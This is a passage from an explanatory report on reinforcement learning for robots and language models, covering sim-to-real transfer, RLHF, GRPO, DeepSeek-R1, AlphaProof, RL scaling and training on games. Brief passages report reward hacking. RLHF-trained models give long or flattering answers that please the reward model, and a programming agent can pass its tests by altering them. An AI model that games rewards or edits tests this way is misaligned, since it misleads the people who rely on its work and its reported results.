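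A team from Delft University of Technology overcame part of this limitation in April 2025 at a competition in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers supplied the drones and the course. Its system, MonoRace, used one camera and a small RL-trained network that sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second (张, 2026, *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, in China's Science and Technology Daily). It reached 100 kilometres per hour and beat all the other autonomous teams. It also beat three human former world champions (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*).

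Human pilots can still beat AI drones. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a different team's drone in the next season's best-of-nine final in January 2026. Kim waited until the drone made a mistake.

### Why handling objects is harder

Robots that fold laundry or plug in cables have benefited much less from simulated practice, partly because contact is hard to simulate. When a finger presses on an object, both surfaces deform, and the object may stick, slip or come loose. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save time by using simpler rules, such as letting the objects overlap slightly and treating the contact as a spring that pushes them apart.

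A 90-gram cube resting on a contact simulated as a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre presses down with about 0.9 newtons, so it sinks in by about 0.9 millimetres. An error of that size hardly matters for a walking robot's foot, but it matters a great deal for a hand pushing a peg into a hole with a tenth of a millimetre to spare. A stiffer spring reduces the error but requires smaller time steps, which slows training. Soft objects such as towels are even harder to simulate because they have no fixed shape, so the simulator has to calculate how every part bends.

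Specifying the reward is the other obstacle. A simulator can measure a robot's walking speed exactly. Akkaya and colleagues could also write a simple reward for the cube, with 5 points for reaching each requested position, a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube, and small amounts for getting closer. Nobody has a comparable formula for a neatly folded shirt or a clean table. Researchers would have to write one for each task, and it might be as flawed as the block-stacking reward that Irpan described. The simulator would also have to reproduce the variety of shirts, stains and crockery in real homes.

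### Learning from demonstrations

Most developers of robots for such work therefore start from human examples. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and predicts the robot's next movement. Gato was an early model of a similar kind. The network is usually pretrained on images and text, and it learns to predict movements from recordings of robots under human control. Developers do not need to write a reward or simulate a towel, because the recordings show people guiding robots to handle real towels correctly.

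As with Gato, the difficulty is getting enough recordings. The robotics company Skild AI used 100,000 hours of pretraining for its S1 model, according to The Rundown AI. That is about 11 years, less than a thousandth of the cube hand's simulated experience, but it covers many more kinds of tasks.

S1 can attempt an unfamiliar task of up to ten minutes after watching one video, without any change to its weights. Its success rate was 66% across four tasks, but DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* cautions that the company chose the tasks and ran the test itself. Another company, Generalist, reported in August 2026 that its GEN-1.5 model succeeded 59% of the time on ten short, simple tasks after seeing 3 to 12 seconds of a demonstration. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model whose pretraining included recordings of people's and robots' movements. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and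 The Last Research Agenda* notes that it can control robots on basic tasks it hasn't practised.

These models can perform a wider range of tasks than ANYmal and Swift. A walking policy takes a speed and direction as its instruction, and no demonstration could get it to clear a table. But the models' success rates of 59% and 66% are too low for factory use and far below the reliability of the best walking robots.

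### Demonstrations followed by simulated practice

RL can make a demonstration-trained model more precise. *VLaRL* (2026) leaves such a model unchanged and trains a second, smaller policy in simulation to correct it:

movement = model's movement + correction

If the large model brings a plug to within 3 millimetres of a socket, for example, the smaller correcting policy only has to learn the last 3 millimetres. Simulated images don't look like real ones, so the correcting policy works from the large model's internal summary of the scene, and a small network makes the simulated summaries resemble real ones. The method raised the success rate on the real robot in all eight combinations of two large models and four tasks involving close contact, although no RL took place on the robot.

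*VLA-Precision* (2026) reviews experiments with simulated training. In one, practice in simulation raised a model's success rate after a single demonstration from 4% to 97%. Another method, which kept simulated training close to real demonstrations, raised success on physical robots by 24% in one case and 20% in another. *VLA-Precision* concludes that the gap between simulation and reality still limits how reliably such gains transfer, and it uses RL on the real robot instead.

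Skild has used self-play to train its robotics model, S1, to play football. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes how S1 first practised dribbling and kicking with human movements as a reference. It then played more than 140 years of simulated football against recent versions of itself, with a reward only for goals. It learned to shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, and can now play against people on a real humanoid. DeepMind had trained miniature humanoids to play one-on-one football by RL in 2024. Skild's work is new because it used self-play to improve a model that already had many other skills. Skild has not shown that football made S1 better at any of those skills, which would matter more for general AI.

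Simulators can also produce demonstrations. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reconstructs real scenes in a simulator and adapts demonstrations to many arrangements of the objects. A humanoid trained only on these adapted demonstrations could walk up to real objects and handle them. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) describes researchers using simulated practice to teach robots the finer work of aligning gears and connecting cables. However, Docca writes for NVIDIA, which sells the simulation tools, and gives no success rates for these tasks.

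### What crosses into the real world

Balance, gait, fast flight and some finger control have transferred from simulation to real robots. For each of these skills, people can state the goal as a number and bound the simulator's errors. Walking robots can also usually recover from mistakes, for example by putting a foot down again after a slip, whereas a hand that drops a cube has failed. This may explain why a robot could hike for 78 minutes without falling while the cube hand rarely completed 43 steps.

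Training in a simulator can't teach a robot anything the simulator doesn't contain. A policy trained on one simulated cube learns nothing about shirts, kitchens or what people want done in them, however long it trains. In the successful cases, the robot did the same task in reality that it had practised in simulation. This kind of transfer is harder than playing a new level of a game, but much narrower than the sufficiency claim requires.

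The results fit the ingredient claim better, with breadth coming from demonstrations and precision from trial and error. Vedder is confident that robotics will settle on large-scale imitation followed by RL in conventional simulators that reproduce real scenes. Leading companies already start with large-scale imitation. It is less certain that the RL will happen in conventional simulators, because there are two alternatives. Developers are building world simulators that learn from video instead of relying on hand-written physics, and RL on real robots avoids the reality gap altogether.

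## Reinforcement learning on top of language models, 2022–2026

Developers of language models added RL to pretraining before robotics companies did, and on a far larger scale. In 2022 the reward came from people's ratings of a model's answers. From 2024 it increasingly came from automatic checks, first on short answers to mathematics problems and later on long computer tasks.

### Rewards from human preferences

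A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as being useful. If a user asked GPT-3 a question, it might reply with more questions, because questions often come in lists on the web. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so OpenAI had people supply the judgement. Its InstructGPT project of 2022 used RL from human feedback in three stages:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
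2. The model wrote several answers to each request and people ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, trained the language model to earn high scores.

The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of what people will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

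If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the rankings. The third stage also penalised the model for moving away from the imitation policy, much as AlphaStar's training had.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained with nearly the same method as InstructGPT. Part of that method came from research on games and simulated robots. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

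Unlike the score in Go, which is exact, a learned reward only approximates human opinion. A policy trained against it for long enough produces answers that score well but that people dislike, such as long or flattering ones. Developers therefore kept this kind of RL short. It made models more useful but gave them little opportunity to surpass the people judging them.

### Rewards from checked answers

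A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores as examples. Such a check is much harder to satisfy by accident, so training can go on for longer.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time spent on each answer, but it didn't publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, along with the model DeepSeek-R1.

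DeepSeek's algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO needs a value function to judge whether a result was better than expected, and for a language model this usually means training a second large network. GRPO uses the model's other attempts at the same problem as the standard of comparison. The model writes a group of answers, each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and its advantage, as given in *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), is

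Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how these numbers change with the success rate, ignoring the small constant.

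| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

When the model gives eight answers to a problem, training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly penalizes a rare wrong one. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

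The update then applies PPO's clipped objective to every token. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the clipping limits at a 20% fall and a 28% rise in a token's probability. If a token in one of the two correct answers had a probability of 0.10, the objective gives no incentive to raise it beyond 0.128. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so the mistaken steps in a correct answer get as much credit as its best idea. This tends to average out over many problems, because mistaken steps appear more often in answers that fail.

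### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, which went directly from pretraining to RL without worked examples of reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes R1-Zero's two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, but neither assessed the reasoning itself.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during RL, and to 86.7% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own steps and started again when they failed, although it was given no demonstrations of this during RL.

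Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero did not learn from scratch. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning written by people, and probably some written by other language models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that researchers have found pretrained models backtrack and verify their work before any RL. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began training the main R1 model with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

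R1-Zero's RL stage more than quadrupled the exam score while using less than 4% as much computing as pretraining its base model. The RL took about 100,000 hours of processor time, and the pretraining took about 2.7 million.

The table of advantages helps explain why this worked so well. A pretrained model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 7.7% of groups of eight, so even hard problems sometimes provide a training signal. A network with random weights, choosing among 50,000 tokens, would write a particular 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. Pretraining solves the exploration problem that kept OpenAI's control run in Minecraft from ever cutting wood.

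### AlphaProof and proof as a game

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the most direct descendant of the game programs. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. DeepMind treated proving a theorem as a game. The position is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is a Lean command that simplifies a statement, splits it into parts or applies a known theorem. The program wins when the list is empty. It loses one point per move, so shorter proofs score better.

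A network of about 3 billion weights proposes proof steps and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search like AlphaZero's examines where those steps lead. The search had to be adapted for steps that split a statement into two parts. Because the program has to prove both, the search values the position by the harder part.

DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Mathematics has no opponent to provide problems of the right difficulty, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving them.

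At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each and trained on them before returning to the original.

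AlphaProof supports the claim that games are a good test bed, because it successfully applied AlphaZero's search and training cycle to mathematics. But Lean, the formal language AlphaProof uses for proofs, resembles Go in the most important respects, since its rules are exact and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

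### Long tasks in software environments

Developers then extended RL from single answers to tasks that take many steps. In a typical programming environment, the agent receives a codebase and a description of a bug. It reads files, edits them, runs the program and checks the output, possibly hundreds of times. It receives a reward at the end if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The task is structured like a Dota 2 game without an opponent, and it is just as difficult to work out which actions mattered.

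Jin and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained a model to build small interactive web applications, a task that rarely has a single right answer. Their environment gives 0 for code with basic errors, 0.1 for an application that would fail when it runs, and between 0.2 and 1 for a working one, depending on how many of the requested features it provides. A language model judges the features against a written list and identifies the lines probably responsible for each fault. If the whole answer was worse than its group's average, training penalises those lines three times as heavily as the rest. RL raised the model's pass rate on one benchmark to 41.25%, which was 14.4 percentage points higher than after imitation alone.

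This resembles the shaped reward for Dota 2, and it brings back the old risk that an agent can earn the reward without doing what was intended. For example, a programming agent can pass its tests by altering them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent AI incidents.

### What came from games and what was new

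Automatic rewards, simulated environments and PPO's clipped objective carried over from games almost unchanged.

Search carried over less well from games to language models. AlphaProof depends on it, but DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search for R1 and abandoned it, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and a value function for partial reasoning was hard to train. R1 and similar models instead explore alternatives within one long answer. Strict self-play has had a smaller role. GRPO compares a model's separate attempts at the same problem, but the problem comes from somebody else.

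The pretrained model was the important new element. It already made sensible attempts, understood instructions in ordinary language, and could take on a new task without a new network. Successful training runs also stopped producing specialists, since a language model that improves at mathematics can still write letters and answer questions about history.

However, the improvement itself does not always spread to other subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen (14 billion weights) and Gemma (12 billion) on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. RL on one subject can therefore damage skills in another, and its effect depends on the starting model.

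### Whether RL adds abilities

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned whether this kind of RL teaches models anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

Models trained with RL solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models often solved more when each had hundreds of attempts.

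| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model three times as good at a single attempt, but the model has lost an ability in the process. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. DeepMind had seen a similar loss of variety in AlphaGo, where RL concentrated the policy network on a single move.

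One objection is that, with a thousand attempts, a correct answer could easily be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. According to Cheng and colleagues, later researchers found that the comparison can change if they check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Others replied that the training had been too short or the problems badly chosen. Researchers at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that prolonged RL did enlarge the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training gets no signal from the problems that need new kinds of reasoning, because every answer the model samples for them is wrong. It argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend what a model can solve.

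Cheng and colleagues found that after RL on mathematics, Qwen did better on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, the same model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

They explain this with a theory in which a model answers in two stages, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. RL makes strategies that worked in training more likely, even on problems where they don't work. If RL favours the right strategy for a new problem, a rare success becomes common. Otherwise, the model may stop solving a problem it could occasionally solve before. In this theory, a model can solve more problems without acquiring a new strategy, so a rise in pass@1024 does not prove that RL has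 created one.

The team also found that RL reduced the average number of strategies Qwen used per problem from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such sets of 16.

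### A few decisive words

Zhang and colleagues looked for where in a model's output RL makes a difference. They took a Qwen model with 4 billion weights that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems in one attempt, and 19.3% after RL. They then generated answers with the original model, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the original's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, alone recovered 35%.

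RL has a larger effect than the 4% figure suggests. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 interventions per answer, and each one changes what the original model writes next. Chess players likewise differ in strength because of the minority of their moves that aren't obvious.

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that RL only makes a model's most likely answers more frequent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. For two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, this would give about 84% and 16%. The method gave a small improvement on an easier set of problems and no consistent improvement on the AIME. Using the original model's most likely token at the points of disagreement also recovered much less than using the trained model's choice. RL had apparently taught the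 model which decision to make at those points, even if the original could occasionally have made it by chance.

The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Part of the loss of variety is therefore a side effect of current training methods and isn't needed for the improvement in accuracy.

The distinction between new abilities and greater reliability becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps and RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing the task rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. The original model could already complete the task on a pass@k test with enough attempts, but for practical purposes the trained model has a new ability. Most of these experiments also used small models and a few hundred training steps, so they don't establish a limit on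 what RL can add to much larger systems.

### How gains grow with RL compute

Researchers have used two formulas for the growth of accuracy R with the amount of compute C spent on RL. One has a ceiling A:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how abruptly accuracy rises. In the other formula, accuracy has no ceiling and rises by the same amount each time compute grows by a given factor. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 processor-hours and B is 1.

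| Processor-hours | With a ceiling | Same gain for each tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 27,000 | 59% | 70% |

The formulas with and without a ceiling agree at first and then diverge, so a short experiment can't show which is right. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. Improvement is much easier to forecast on tasks that resemble the training problems than on other tasks.

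RL from scratch has similar regularities. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at DeepMind trained agents on two games with generated levels. They rated the agents by comparing their scores on identical levels, treating each level as a match. Every tenfold increase in compute added 241 rating points in one game and 224 in the other, so the stronger agent did better on about four levels out of five. The pattern held well enough to guide training runs with up to 100 times the compute. But over one range of compute in one game, they found that the best network size fell as compute grew, and they doubt that every environment has such laws. Like the 2023 scaling study that included Dota 2, their study measured only skill at the games.

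### The mathematical results of 2026

By late 2026, pretrained language models further trained with RL had produced results beyond anything in their training text. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

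In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample. The same month, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the main result has a proof in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, more than had been solved from 1992 to 2025.

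These results contradict the common objection that a language model trained on human writing can only repeat what people already know. They also fit Silver and Sutton's view that learning from experience makes discovery possible. But they don't show that RL was responsible. Neither company has published how much RL its models received or what those models could have done without it, and a mathematician contributed to the approach in the Riemann hypothesis case.

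Mathematics also suits RL unusually well, because a computer can check the work. In a discussion recorded in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, described how progress might still stall. Models could become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap could remain between those tasks and real work. He thought this unlikely, because he already saw RL producing skills that carry over. John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, agreed that such a gap was the most plausible obstacle. He added that models can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times as productive, because weaknesses in the models' judgement hold up the work.

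### How much comes from pretraining and how much from RL

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). These figures allow a rough division of credit between pretraining and later training. The loss measures how well a model predicts text before any RL. It is the same average that gave GPT-3's bits per word, but with natural logarithms. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge.

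Yet OpenAI's figures show long periods in which prediction hardly improved while the models got much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. However, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The measurements use a small collection of OpenAI's own code, so part of the change may reflect a greater emphasis on code in training.

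Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on how powerful their models may become. Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objected that the loss does not depend on RL at all and so misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

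| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than both models at predicting text, but scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

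This is the clearest public evidence that training after pretraining matters a great deal, but RL doesn't account for all 22 points. Developers also improved their other training data during this period, and o1 and o3 use much more computation on each answer. RL trained them to use that computation well, so the gain from extra computation is hard to separate from the gain from RL.

Ivanov made the most direct estimate of the two shares in a November 2026 LessWrong post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he estimated that capability grew by 6.9 points a year among models that were equally good at predicting text, while the best open models as a whole gained 13.3. By this estimate, 52% of the progress came from something other than better prediction, with a range of 35% to 75%. As in Kaplan's comparison, that share includes every improvement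 made after pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

The timing of progress provides weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to RL and reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025. He suggests that each acceleration may mark when the company began large-scale RL for reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research, and the dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

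The amount of compute used for RL doesn't measure its contribution either. R1-Zero's RL used less than 4% as much processor time as pretraining, while xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025 as having used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The two stages also depend on each other. A better pretrained model solves more problems at least occasionally, so fewer of its groups of answers are entirely wrong, and it can learn from more problems during RL. To separate the two contributions, a leading laboratory would have to apply different amounts of RL to pretrained models of different quality, test them all with the same thinking time, and publish the results.

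## Games as training and as tests for language models, 2025–2026

Most of the verifiable rewards that improved language models came from mathematics and programming problems, which people had to collect. A game provides endless new positions and its own score. Starting in 2025, several research groups therefore trained language models on games and tested them on mathematics, science and programming. Others used unfamiliar games to test how well the strongest models learn.

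### Self-play in three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a poker game with only three cards, and a negotiation in which two players trade wood and gold that they value differently. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw.

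The same network plays both sides, which causes trouble when one side has an advantage. The first player in tic-tac-toe tends to win, and would get credit for its position as well as its play. The researchers therefore keep a running average b of the reward R for each role in each game, and subtract it to get the advantage A:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here α sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player's average is 0.4, a win has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss has −1.4. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model gradually stopped writing reasoning, and its test scores fell.

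They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
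| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three large gains in mathematics from playing simple games were all in base models, which had been trained only to predict text. Llama and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Part of what the base models learned may therefore have been how to work through a question and give a final answer, which almost any reward could teach. The imitation runs support this, since they produced about half the gain in the smaller Qwen model.

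Self-play still did better than imitation on average for all five models. It also did better than practice against a fixed opponent. A model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5% but improved less on the reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues think it had found weaknesses in that one opponent.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same games but had GPT-4 grade the reasoning during training. They replaced the advantage with

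A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ, between 0 and 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ, between −1 and 1, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. "King beats Queen" gets a low φ, and listing the cases and computing an expected value gets a high one. A win with an advantage of 0.6, a φ of 0.5 and a ψ of 1 counts as 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

This raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 67.9% to 77.9% on a programming test. There are only 30 AIME problems, so the doubling amounts to three more correct answers. GPT-4's grades also gave the model outside guidance on what good reasoning looks like, so the gains can't all be credited to the games.

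Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL with its published code and got weaker results. Across the eight tests the two papers share, the average gain was 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and on one mathematics set the score fell from 50% to 45%. The untrained model's scores also differed between the papers, so the testing conditions were not identical. The size of the benefit evidently depends on details of training and testing.

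### Snake and rotated objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two games. In the first, a version of Snake with two competing snakes, the model saw a position and had to name the best and worst next moves. In the second, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°. Every question had a known answer, so the training resembled a quiz about games more than actual play.

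The researchers compared their model with MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on mathematics problems with pictures.

| Average score (%) | Untrained | Trained on both games | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | 28.4 |
| Arithmetic about 3D scenes | 54.9 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |

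The game-trained model's large lead in geometry is misleading. It comes from one of two tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the untrained model scored 45.6%. So large a drop suggests a problem with the form of MM-Eureka's answers. MM-Eureka was slightly ahead on the other geometry test. Outside geometry, the two kinds of training worked about equally well, which is still surprising because the game questions contained no equations or worked solutions.

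The most convincing evidence comes from the controls. Training only on Snake raised the average over the first three rows from 49.1% to 62.3%. When random moves were marked as correct, the average reached only 49.4%, so the improvement depended on rewarding the right moves. In a copy that learned the same answers by imitation, the average fell to 47.2%.

The instructions for Snake, partly written by GPT-4o, also gave the model suggestions for how to reason, such as counting the horizontal and vertical steps to each apple. Without these suggestions, the average was 59.5%.

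Xie and colleagues also tested the model on seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pacman, and its score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

### Games compared with mathematics and code

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) trained the same model on games, mathematics and code under similar conditions, which none of these experiments did.

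GlyphBench is a set of 362 game tasks for language models, including mazes, dungeons, puzzles and small arcade games. It presents each game as a grid of characters with a key to the symbols, so the model gets the layout without having to interpret an image. The model chooses a named action, such as moving right, and receives the next grid.

The researchers used an algorithm similar to GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 100 of these tasks. Training took 100 steps of 1,024 episodes each. On new instances of the same tasks, the average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

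Two other copies of the model trained with the same learning rate and batch size, one on 100 difficult mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. All four versions were then tested on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems in algebra, logic, geometry and similar subjects. Each version had three attempts at each problem.

| Training | Correct answers |
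|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Code | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games therefore improved the model's reasoning outside games more than the usual kinds of training did. The improvement over the untrained model is large enough to take seriously. In a version of the test with shorter answers, accuracy on the 23 kinds of problem that weren't games rose from 48.5% to 58.1%.

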